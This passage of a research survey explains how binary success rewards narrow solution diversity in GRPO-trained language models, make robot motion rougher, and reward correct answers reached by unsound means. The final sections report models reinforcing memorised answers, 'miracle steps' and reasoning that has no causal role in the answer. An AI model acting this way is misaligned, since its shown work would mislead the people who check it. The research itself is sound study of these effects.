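In the five-output example, one candidate policy is 93% correct and keeps the 10:22:18 ratio. A second is 98% correct but gives output 3 on 88% of attempts. Their KL divergences are about 0.44 and 1.22, so the second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. The filtered model would score higher than both at that β, but training cannot produce it if the trained model cannot represent it.

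Dymetman argues that policies that are almost always correct also tend to be narrow. A model only has to make the right next token very likely at each position to memorize one correct answer, but it has to coordinate its choices wherever correct answers diverge to reproduce the whole mix of them.

Dymetman tests the idea on outputs of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. An output is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible outputs are correct. The trained model conditions its last token only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. At β = 0.5, it spreads its outputs over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2, 97% of its outputs are 000, 111 or 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% are 000.

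The model's limits don't explain that last step from three outputs to one, because a model that picks the first token at random and copies it twice is always correct and stays within the restriction. It also has a lower KL divergence than one that always writes 000, so it scores higher, but training didn't reach it. Dymetman reports a similar failure when the model *can* represent the filtered model, because the strong early pull towards correctness leads training to a narrow policy first. Starting from a solution found with a larger β reduced the problem considerably.

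The formula for the best distribution, its limit as β approaches zero and the identity for comparing policies are proved. Dymetman calls the claim that a small β makes practical language models collapse onto a few outputs "a qualitative prediction". It rests on the argument about memorization and on this small example.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that the usual penalty applies when a model produces outputs the base model found unlikely, but not when it drops valid ones. In the five-output example, a model that always gives output 2 has a KL divergence of 1.51, against 0.69 for the filtered model. With β = 0.01, this difference lowers the reward by less than 0.01 points. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes reversing the divergence to KL(a‖q), which becomes infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to anything the base model could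 produce.

### Groups in which every attempt succeeds

Many developers train language models with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same prompt. If attempt i receives reward Rᵢ, its *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. An elegant proof and a clumsy one get the same +1.73.

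If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, their rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. A model that is right 90% of the time on a prompt produces eight correct attempts in 43% of groups, and one that is right 99% of the time does so in 92% of them. The prompts a model solves most reliably therefore give GRPO the least training signal about how the model solves them.

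*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system built on GRPO, reports that the number of prompts with only correct attempts keeps rising during training. To address this, the system uses *dynamic sampling*, which discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward and draws others until the batch is full. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the discarded share eventually levels off below 100% because the model still gets mixed results on some prompts.

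Getting a mixed result can take many attempts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that with success rate p, it takes an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to get at least one success and one failure. That is 3 attempts at p = 0.5, but about 100 at p = 0.99. *Where Groups Split* (2026) instead tries to predict which prompts will produce mixed groups and gives those to GRPO. These methods reduce the training effort wasted on groups without a gradient, but they do not make one correct attempt score higher than another, which would require a reward for something other than correctness.

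### How group size affects rare solutions

Mixed groups do produce a gradient, but they may not contain the rarer kinds of success. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how often this happens. If μ is the overall chance of success and τ the chance of a particular rare success, the probability that a group of N attempts has mixed rewards but misses the rare success is

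(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term is the chance that no attempt in the group is the rare success. The other two terms subtract the groups that are all correct or all wrong, which produce no gradient.

For the robot, μ = 0.40 and the smooth crossing has τ = 0.10. The probability of an update that leaves out the smooth crossing is 36% with groups of two, 52% with groups of four, 41% with groups of eight and 3% with groups of 32. Very small groups often produce no update at all, and large groups usually include the smooth crossing, so the risk is highest for intermediate sizes. For rarer solutions, it peaks at larger group sizes.

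Plyusov and colleagues first checked the idea in a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct action rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small share of the correct actions, and most of the others lost probability.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on roughly 39,000 mathematics problems with a success-or-failure reward. They measured *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and *pass@256*, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct. A model can improve on pass@1 and get worse on pass@256 if it answers familiar problems more reliably but no longer finds the unusual answers it occasionally found before.

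The F-GRPO method multiplies all advantages in a group by (1 − share correct)^γ, where the positive number γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 0.5, a group with one correct attempt out of eight keeps about 94% of its usual weight, and a group with seven keeps about 35%. Training therefore puts less weight on reinforcing what the model already does well. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

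| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |
| GRPO, groups of 8, lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO, groups of 8, KL penalty | 37.2% | 72.0% |

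With groups of eight sampled answers, GRPO more than tripled pass@1 but lowered pass@256 below the base model's. F-GRPO recovered almost all of that drop. Across three models and three variants of GRPO, F-GRPO raised average pass@256 on mathematics in all nine comparisons without lowering average pass@1.

To study rare solutions, Plyusov and colleagues sampled 800 answers to each of 256 training problems from the base model and kept the 1% of correct answers that were least likely under that model, 1,263 in all. Every trained model gave these answers a lower probability, but the drop in log-probability was more than three times as large after GRPO with groups of eight as with groups of two. F-GRPO reduced the drop by about a third.

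Part of the benefit may come from smaller updates. Lowering GRPO's learning rate to match the average effect of F-GRPO recovered 5.1 points of F-GRPO's 6.2-point gain in pass@256. A KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001 did even better on that measure, although its pass@1 was 1.4 points lower than F-GRPO's.

Lochab and colleagues also tested F-GRPO while evaluating their own rival method. On three models, it raised the average chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts by 1.5 to 3.2 points over GRPO. But it lowered pass@1 on all three, by 0.7 to 2.7 points, so better coverage sometimes comes with lower accuracy on a single attempt.

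### Does training really make models less diverse?

A fall in pass@256 is weak evidence that a model has lost alternative solutions. Plyusov and colleagues tested GRPO on mazes for which they accepted only one sequence of moves. Early in training, the model's chance of finding that sequence in many attempts often fell, then recovered. Since there were no alternative solutions to lose, the model must have become worse at some mazes while it improved at others.

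d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid this ambiguity by counting different solutions. Their benchmark has tasks such as graph colouring, algebra and Python programming, and its verifier identifies which solution an answer represents as well as whether it is correct. Rewording an answer doesn't count as a new solution. They then ask how likely two correct answers to the same problem are to be different solutions. If the successful crossings are 75% rough and 25% smooth, that probability is 0.375, and after the drift to 24 to 1 it is about 0.08.

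They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, with three versions of this kind of reinforcement learning in five subject areas. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In Python, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, but after one version of the training it did so for as few as 22. This is the clearest evidence that training itself narrows the range of correct solutions, although it comes from small models and problems designed to have several answers.

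d'Aliberti and colleagues also found very little variety in finished commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, solved a set of 128 graph-colouring problems correctly in all 1,024 attempts. Yet eight attempts at the same problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings. On Python problems with several hundred known solutions on average, 512 attempts found between one and four. These models had no before-and-after comparison, so the results don't show how much of the narrowness came from success-or-failure rewards.

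If the more common solutions are learned because training keeps sampling and reinforcing them, training on rare solutions equally often should help. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model found during training and trained it on all of them equally. This improved both accuracy and diversity at three model sizes. Lochab and colleagues instead made larger updates for correct answers that the model was less likely to produce. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of mathematical expressions unique to one correct answer was 0.218, compared with 0.150 under GRPO.

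Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing expected reward and argues that a KL penalty only works against it. Lochab and colleagues and d'Aliberti and colleagues say that the goal values all correct solutions equally and that the collapse comes from how solutions are sampled and updated during training. The robot example fits the second explanation better, since 95% rough crossings and 95% smooth crossings would have earned the same reward.

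Training does not always reduce coverage. In Plyusov and colleagues' results, GRPO with groups of two raised pass@256 on mathematics from 70.5% to 75.0%. They also cite researchers who argue that long or carefully scaled training can extend what a model can solve, and they treat the question as open. But on their three benchmarks outside mathematics, the base Qwen2.5-7B model averaged 70.7% pass@256, and none of its trained versions matched that.

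## How differently do robots act when they succeed equally often?

Robotics researchers usually judge a policy by its success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal. Like a success-or-failure reward, a success rate doesn't capture how the robot reaches the goal. Several research groups have therefore also recorded how robots move, and found large differences between policies with similar success rates.

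### Two ways to pack a box

*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) tested policies on eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as packing a box, lifting a tray and turning a valve. The policies learned by imitating about 3,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering the simulated robot in virtual reality.

Two of the six policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned each task separately. The other four were *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They were GR00T N1.6, X-VLA and two versions of π0.5 that differ in how many weights the training adjusted.

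Wang and colleagues recorded 13 measures besides the success rate. One is how far through the stages of the task the robot got. The others cover time and distance, collisions and slipping objects, jerk, and how closely the two arms moved together. To estimate jerk, they took four successive positions of the hand, recorded Δt apart, and calculated

|xₜ₊₃ − 3xₜ₊₂ + 3xₜ₊₁ − xₜ| / Δt³

They then averaged this over the attempt. The table compares two policies on two of the tasks.

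| Task | Policy | Success rate | Jerk | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack Box | π0.5 | 54% | 27.6 m/s³ | 4.6 m |
| Pack Box | ACT | 48% | 6.8 m/s³ | 1.7 m |
| Lift Tray | π0.5 | 32% | 31.3 m/s³ | 4.8 m |
| Lift Tray | ACT | 26% | 6.1 m/s³ | 1.4 m |

Each success rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so we can't tell from either task which policy succeeds more often. But π0.5 moved its hands about three times as far, with four to five times the jerk. Collisions can differ even more. When stacking two blocks, GR00T succeeded in 4% of attempts and Diffusion Policy in 6%, but the arms bumped into the robot itself 23.6 times per attempt under GR00T and 2.0 times under Diffusion Policy.

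Across all eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate also came first in 34 of the 104 comparisons on other measures, or 33%. A policy picked at random from six would come first in about 17%, so the success rate carries some information about the other measures, but not much.

Wang and colleagues report average jerk and path length even for policies that never succeeded, so these averages include failed attempts. About half of the Pack Box attempts in the table failed, and a robot that waves its arms about after dropping something would look jerky on average even if its successful attempts were smooth.

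Low jerk doesn't always indicate skill, either. The human demonstrations of Pack Box averaged a jerk of 28.2 m/s³, slightly more than π0.5's, but people finished in about a fifth of ACT's time. Slowing a motion to half speed cuts its jerk to an eighth, because jerk is distance divided by time cubed. Wang and colleagues attribute the policies' smoothness to how they generate actions rather than to better control, and note that people steering a robot remotely make many small corrections.

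The success rate is still useful. Relative to its average, it varied more between policies than any other measure did, partly because several policies almost never succeeded.

### Thirteen successes against fourteen

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) compared how two policies moved, using only successful attempts. A real two-armed robot had to pick up an energy bar and place it on a wooden tray. They ran each policy twice from each of ten starting arrangements, and the person who scored the attempts did not know which policy was running. Policy A succeeded 13 times out of 20 and policy B 14 times, a difference far too small to show that B is better.

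For the successful attempts, they compared smoothness in two ways:

- *Spectral arc length* (SPARC) starts from the hand's speed over time and splits it into slow and fast rhythms. It then measures the length of the curve that shows how strong each rhythm is. One smooth reach gives a short curve, while stops and starts add bumps that lengthen it. The score is the negative of that length, so scores closer to zero mean smoother motion.
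- Counting the peaks in speed is simpler. A hand that speeds up once and slows down once has a single peak, and every hesitation adds another.

Policy B was smoother on both measures. The policies also failed differently. In six of its seven failures, policy A could not grasp the bar or dropped it too early. Policy B picked up the bar in all 20 attempts, and in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar down somewhere else. The engineers would have to fix a different problem in each policy, and a user with fragile goods would probably prefer policy B because it doesn't drop things.

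Successes can differ just as much within a single policy. In another task, a robot arm had to push a bowl of imitation fruit across a table. One policy's smoothest success had a SPARC score of −2.72 and took 4 seconds. Its least smooth success scored −11.13 and took 15 seconds, and the arm moved back and forth above the bowl before touching it.

People may also disagree about what counts as a success. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate for a few seconds with the empty cup and then tip it over on the table. Two called this a failure and one called it a success. The two presumably cared about the cup as well as the ice, and whether a 0/1 score reflects that depends on who defines success. For the energy bar, Kress-Gazit and colleagues defined success by where the bar and tray ended up, so an attempt where the robot hit other objects could still count as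 a success.

### The shortest path is not always the fastest

Researchers who study robot navigation often use a score that combines success with one aspect of how the robot got there. *Success weighted by path length* (SPL) is

SPL = S · L / max(P, L)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, L is the length of the shortest possible path and P is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that reaches the goal by a path twice as long as necessary scores 0.5.

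Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, found that SPL can give the slower robot the higher score. They compared a robot that can only drive straight or turn on the spot with one that has the same top speeds but can also turn while driving. The first robot has to stop at every corner, which makes its motion jerky but keeps its path short. The second drives round corners in a curve, so it travels slightly further but arrives sooner. SPL also doesn't penalize pausing or turning back and forth on the spot, since neither makes the path longer.

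Their replacement, *success weighted by completion time* (SCT), is

SCT = S · T / max(C, T)

where C is the time the robot took and T is the shortest time in which a robot with those top speeds could have arrived. To estimate T, they wrote a program that searches for the fastest path around the obstacles.

A test with a real robot in an apartment shows the difference. The reported scores imply that the shortest path was about 4.94 m and the fastest possible time was about 22.5 s.

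| Robot | Distance | Time | SPL | SCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops to turn | 5.59 m | 61.0 s | 4.94/5.59 = 0.88 | 22.5/61.0 = 0.37 |
| Turns while driving | 5.78 m | 41.7 s | 4.94/5.78 = 0.85 | 22.5/41.7 = 0.54 |

The robot that turned while driving arrived 19 seconds sooner and still got the lower SPL.

SCT rewards smooth turning only because turning smoothly saves time. In the earlier example of a 10 m drive, both robots drive straight, so both have an SPL of 1. The robot that uses full throttle and full brake has an SCT of 1, while the gentle one, which takes 7.60 s instead of 4.47 s, has an SCT of 0.59. A designer who wants to keep the soup from spilling would need another measure.

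Yokoyama and colleagues trained their robots by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for every step that shortened the remaining path. In one version, they gradually removed this bonus until only a reward for success and a small penalty per step remained. In simulation, the average SCT of a robot that could turn while driving rose from 0.82 to 0.89, and its success rate from 93% to 99%. The bonus had encouraged the shortest path rather than the fastest. Removing it made almost no difference to the robot that had to stop at corners, because its shortest and fastest paths are much the same.

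### A robot that pushed instead of grasping

The policies in *RoboEval* and in the study by Kress-Gazit and colleagues learned by imitation, without any reward, so their rough movements must have come from something else, such as the demonstrations or the design of the policy. The studies show that a success count can't distinguish a smooth policy from a rough one, but they provide no evidence that a reward for success makes robots rough.

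In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) first trained OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, to imitate demonstrations. They then let it practise in simulation using GRPO, giving every action in an attempt the same reward, based only on whether the attempt succeeded.

To encourage the model to try new things, they used dynamic sampling to avoid groups with identical rewards, let each update raise the probability of unlikely actions further, and made the model choose actions more randomly during practice. They also left out the KL penalty, which would have kept the model closer to the behaviour it had learned from the demonstrations.

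In one task, the robot has to move a can to a spot beside a pot. In all the demonstrations, the robot grasps the can, carries it and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can into place instead. Li, Zuo and colleagues named this behaviour "pushcut" and present it as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover actions that the demonstrations did not contain. In the conference version of their paper (2026), they report that success on this task rose from 28.1% to 61.2% after the robot had imitated 1,000 demonstrations and practised on 1,000 simulated scenes.

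This doesn't contradict the tendency of training to reinforce whichever success is already most common, because that tendency depends on the rival methods being equally reliable. If attempts to grasp often fail and pushes rarely do, pushing earns more reward on average.

The model only has to try pushing now and then. If 5% of attempts were pushes, about a third of groups of eight would contain at least one. When a push is the only success in such a group, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.6, which strongly reinforces pushing. This explanation is likely but not established, because it depends on how reliable each method was at the time.

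Whether the push is a good solution depends on what the designer wanted from the task. If the can is sealed and the table is clear, the push seems fine, because the can ends up in the right place and the robot avoids a grasp that it often got wrong. The demonstrators may have grasped the can out of habit and not cared how it got there.

Pushing the can is worse than grasping it if the can is open and full, or if a wine glass stands in the way. Pushing also works only when the can and the target are on the same surface. A robot that no longer grasped objects could not put the can on a shelf, and the designer could not tell this from its training score. The reward is underspecified only if the designer cares about such cases.

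The demonstrations can't settle whether the push is a fault, because they show what people did but not which parts mattered to them. A designer could test the push with a full cup, an obstacle and a raised target. Those tests would show whether the robot has found an easier method for an easy case or has lost a skill it will need.

### Jerk before and after reinforcement learning

*SmoothVLA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of motion. It measures jerk in two versions of OpenVLA, a VLA closely related to the one that learned to push. One version had only imitated demonstrations, and the other had also been trained by reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. Both were tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks divided into four groups.

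| Tasks | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Increase in jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.337 m/s³ | 0.360 m/s³ | 7% |
| Object | 0.374 m/s³ | 0.390 m/s³ | 4% |
| Goal | 0.383 m/s³ | 0.407 m/s³ | 6% |
| Long | 0.402 m/s³ | 0.448 m/s³ | 11% |

Jerk rose in all four groups, by about 7% on average. When the task was to put a can of soup in a basket, the second version also took detours and trembled near the can before grasping it. Li, Shi and colleagues attribute the rough motion to random exploration combined with the sparse reward, since the robot picks up unnecessary movements while it explores and the reward does not discourage them. On their account, rough motion can arise without the time pressure that leads to bang-bang control.

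However, the increase is small, and the results come without margins of error. Li, Shi and colleagues also use these results to motivate their own method for making robots move more smoothly.

*Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) shows a much larger increase. It compares several ways of improving π0.5. One of them, RLT, uses reinforcement learning to produce a specialist for each task. Another, REPAIR, trains a VLA on what such specialists have learned. Both succeeded in every trial of all six tasks, so success rate can't distinguish them.

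| Task | Success after imitation | Jerk after imitation | Jerk with RLT | Jerk with REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a stick | 30% | 4.2 m/s³ | 15.7 m/s³ | 5.1 m/s³ |
| Inserting a peg, one arm | 33% | 3.3 m/s³ | 4.7 m/s³ | 3.3 m/s³ |
| Inserting a peg, two arms | 0% | – | 10.3 m/s³ | 6.5 m/s³ |
| Bagging | 13% | 4.7 m/s³ | 7.2 m/s³ | 4.6 m/s³ |
| Clearing a table | 20% | 4.7 m/s³ | 10.4 m/s³ | 4.5 m/s³ |
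| Drawer | 0% | – | 16.7 m/s³ | 9.9 m/s³ |

RLT raised jerk by a factor of 1.4 to 3.7 on all four tasks that allow a comparison. The rise may not be due to the reward alone, since a robot that learns from its own exploration also has less reason to move like the people who taught it. But REPAIR succeeded just as often with much less jerk, so these tasks did not require rough motion. On the two-arm peg task, its attempts were also shorter, so the robot didn't have to give up speed to move smoothly.

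Jerk values from different studies are hard to compare because the calculation magnifies small measurement errors. If a robot records its position ten times a second, an error of 1 mm in a single position can change the calculated jerk by 3 m/s³. At twenty times a second, the same error can change it by 24 m/s³. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) had this problem with a real robot placing an orange. For one of its two methods, jerk at individual steps averaged 88 m/s³ with a standard deviation of 132. Averages over each attempt differed clearly between the methods, at 87.8 and 46.3 m/s³, although the robot moved at a similar speed with both.

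Safety can also change separately from success. In *Video2Sim2Real*, Oiu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot hand to correct movements copied from a video of a person. They rewarded it for moving the object along the path shown in the video. When they added rewards for approaching, touching and lifting the object, average success rose slightly, from 49.5% to 52.9%, but the share of safe attempts fell from 42.9% to 29.0%. An attempt counted as safe if it stayed close to the demonstrated behaviour and avoided unwanted collisions. Results varied so much between the seven tasks that the change may be partly due to chance, and these rewards were more detailed than a plain 0 or 1. Still, the results suggest that extra feedback about a task won't necessarily make a robot safer if none of it concerns safety.

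### Why attempts sometimes get shorter

Reinforcement learning can improve some aspects of a robot's behaviour. *VLA-RL* (2025) reports that attempts became shorter during training and interprets this as a sign of more efficient movement. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) also found that attempts were shorter than after imitation, and suggests that the robot may have found better strategies than the demonstrators used. But *PolicyTrim* (2026) points out that a binary reward does not favour short successes over long ones.

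The average attempt may have become shorter partly because fewer attempts fail. Suppose a robot takes 200 steps when it succeeds and runs to the limit of 500 steps when it fails. If its success rate rises from 50% to 80%, its average attempt falls from 350 steps to 260, even though its successes are no quicker. Comparing only successful attempts would remove this effect.

The successful attempts themselves may also become quicker. A discount or a tight time limit would encourage this. Even without either, a reward for success favours shorter attempts, because every extra step with an object in the gripper is another chance to drop it. This holds only until the robot moves so fast that its speed causes failures.

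## Do language models rewarded for correct results reach them by sound means?

A question-answering system can be right for a bad reason, much as a robot can reach its goal by driving towards a lamp that happens to be there. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem in an earlier generation of language systems. The paper's system read a question about a table and wrote a short program, similar to a database query, to look up the answer. It received a reward of 1 if the program returned the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

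In one of their examples, the question is which nation won the most silver medals. In the table, the United States leads with 12, one more than China, and also has the most gold medals and the top rank. A program that picks the row with the most silver returns "USA", but so do programs that pick the row with the most gold or the top rank. All three earn a reward of 1. If China had won two more silver medals, only the first program would have been right.

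The other two are cases of *accidental success*, where the model reaches the rewarded result by luck or by a rule that will fail in other cases. A stricter check of the answer wouldn't catch them, because "USA" is the correct answer.

### Telling accidental successes from useful ones

To see how much harm accidental successes do, Agarwal and colleagues built a small maze with 14 deadly traps. Agents that could not see the maze received written directions to the goal, in reverse order to make the task harder. The experimenters gave the agents successful paths to learn from, so they didn't have to find any themselves. One agent learned only from paths that followed the directions, while another also learned from paths that reached the goal without following them.

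Both agents succeeded in about 100% of the training mazes. In 300 new mazes, the first succeeded 92.6% of the time and the second 69.8%. The accidental successes had lowered the second agent's success rate in new mazes by about 23 points, an effect that was not visible in the training scores.

Agarwal and colleagues then tried to learn a reward that could rank the successes. It has the form

R′(a) = R(a) · (φ₁f₁(a) + φ₂f₂(a) + …)

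where R(a) is the original 0 or 1 for attempt a. Each f is a feature of the attempt, such as the length of the program, and each φ is an adjustable weight. Failures still earn 0 because R(a) multiplies everything else.

The system had no labels showing which programs were accidental. It took a training step with the current weights, measured how well the updated policy did on held-out questions, and changed the weights in the direction that would have improved that result. The idea is that a program that sorts by gold will often fail on another table, so learning from it should lower the held-out score. The learned reward came to favour shorter programs that matched more of the terms in the question.

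In the maze, this raised success from 69.8% to 74.5%, still far below 92.6%. On two sets of questions about real tables, WikiTableQuestions and WikiSQL, the full method beat the previous best by 1.2 and 2.4 percentage points. A better search for successful programs accounted for 0.4 and 1.8 points of those gains, and the learned reward accounted for the remaining 0.8 and 0.6.

The modest gains are understandable because the held-out questions also used a 0/1 reward. If the country with the most gold usually has the most silver in those tables too, sorting by gold will usually be marked correct there as well. The timing of the correction mattered. When Agarwal and colleagues trained with the plain reward and re-ranked the system's programs only after training, one version of the re-ranking lowered accuracy by 3.0 points and the other raised it by only 0.2.

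### Correct answers with faulty steps

Today's language models usually write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer a mathematics problem. In the most common form of training, the verifier checks only the final answer, so a correct answer is rewarded whatever the reasoning contains.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion parameters, by rewarding correct results. Four annotators then looked for correct answers with unsound solutions and sorted the faults into six types.

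| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0, when x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring the rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after several confused steps, with no derivation | 21 |
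| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case the problem needs | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These faults aren't equally serious. Someone who only needs the number may not mind a missing check for division by zero, but crossing out the sixes gives the wrong answer for almost any other fraction.

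To investigate where the answers reached through miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues told the model to answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them 83% of the time for problems on which the model had taken a miracle step, and 63% of the time for problems on which its solution had other faults. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, because many of the correct answers are integers between 0 and 999 or algebraic expressions. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized some answers before reinforcement learning began, but they acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation.

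Stronger models also made such mistakes. Mang and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that the small model had solved only by unsound means. GPT-5 reached the answer unsoundly in 4 of 29 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These shares are a poor guide to how the models do on ordinary problems, because all 32 problems invite this kind of failure. Newer models have since replaced all four.

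The annotators did not compare the model with its untrained version, so none of this shows that the reward caused the faults. The best evidence on whether it did comes from a second copy of the model, which Mang and colleagues rewarded for the quality of the whole solution. The second copy took 50 miracle steps, compared with 175 for the first. The AI judge that counted these steps agreed well with human experts, but it had also written the marking criteria for the second copy.

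### Why rewarding answers might still improve reasoning

A reward that doesn't depend on the reasoning can still improve it if sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem about GRPO.

Let α be the chance of a correct answer when the reasoning is sound, β the chance when it is unsound, and c the share of attempts with sound reasoning. The average reward is then

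μ = cα + (1 − c)β

In a large group, with σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −c(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes sound reasoning more likely. Wen and colleagues call the assumption that α > β *logical coherence*. They expect it to hold because pretraining on text gives models a strong tendency to reason logically.

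Suppose that 30% of attempts are sound, and that sound attempts are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time. Sound attempts then have an average advantage of about +1.00. Unsound attempts average about −0.43, so training makes them less common, but only because most of them fail. An unsound attempt that is right gets +1.20, the same as a sound attempt that is right. About a third of the correct answers in this example come from unsound attempts, and training reinforces all of those attempts.

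How often it fails depends partly on the kind of question. A random guess at an integer between 0 and 999 is right one time in a thousand, but a guess between two labels is right about half the time. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) train a model to give one of two verdicts on whether a source document supports a claim. They point out that under a binary reward, a correct verdict with poor reasoning earns 1, while good reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict earns 0, the same as unreadable output. If β in the example rises from 20% to 50%, the advantage of sound reasoning falls to about +0.58, and more than half of the rewarded attempts are unsound.

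The theorem also treats all unsound reasoning as one group, which can hide a shortcut that works very well. The next table splits the unsound attempts from the first example into two kinds without changing their overall success rate of 20%.

| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Chance of being right | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 30% | 90% | +1.00 |
| Recalling a memorized answer | 10% | 95% | +1.10 |
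| Other unsound reasoning | 60% | 7.5% | −0.68 |

The assumption still holds, because 90% is more than 20%, but training on average reinforces attempts that recall an answer slightly more than sound ones. Once training has removed the ordinary mistakes, recall is the only unsound method left, so β rises to 95%. The assumption then fails, and sound reasoning has a negative advantage.

Wen and colleagues expect the opposite trend, with α rising and β falling as training continues. They accept that the assumption may fail when a bias in the base model happens to produce correct answers, and that training could then reinforce the bias. Experiments are needed to determine which trend occurs.

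### What happened when researchers checked the reasoning

Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. They used pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the correct answer, and a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. A smaller AI model judged each attempt's reasoning several times, and the researchers hand-checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems.

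With enough attempts, the base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@K. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized their answers.

This is another reason to be careful when using pass@256 to measure what training destroys. Some of the base model's rare successes were correct answers with bad reasoning, and losing those matters little. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, though, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

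Wen and colleagues also repeated the training to see when the reasoning improved. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning began to rise within the first few steps and kept rising. But even once the model answered nearly all of the easier training problems correctly, a substantial fraction of its solutions to them still contained flaws. So answer rewards can improve reasoning and still leave much of it unsound, which fits what Mang and colleagues found in their smaller model.

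A solution can also look sound without having anything to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether models use the reasoning they write. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability pₖ that it gave the same answer as before. If the full reasoning has T tokens, their measure of causal importance is

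CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1, …, T

Here JS, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A score near 0 means that the model's answer was already settled before it wrote the reasoning. A second measure, sufficiency, is whether another model gives the same answer when it sees only the reasoning as when it also sees the question. The researchers removed the answer from the reasoning before this test.

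Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with rewards for the answer alone. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In one of these 18, which involves rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan, and it never worked out the intermediate grids.

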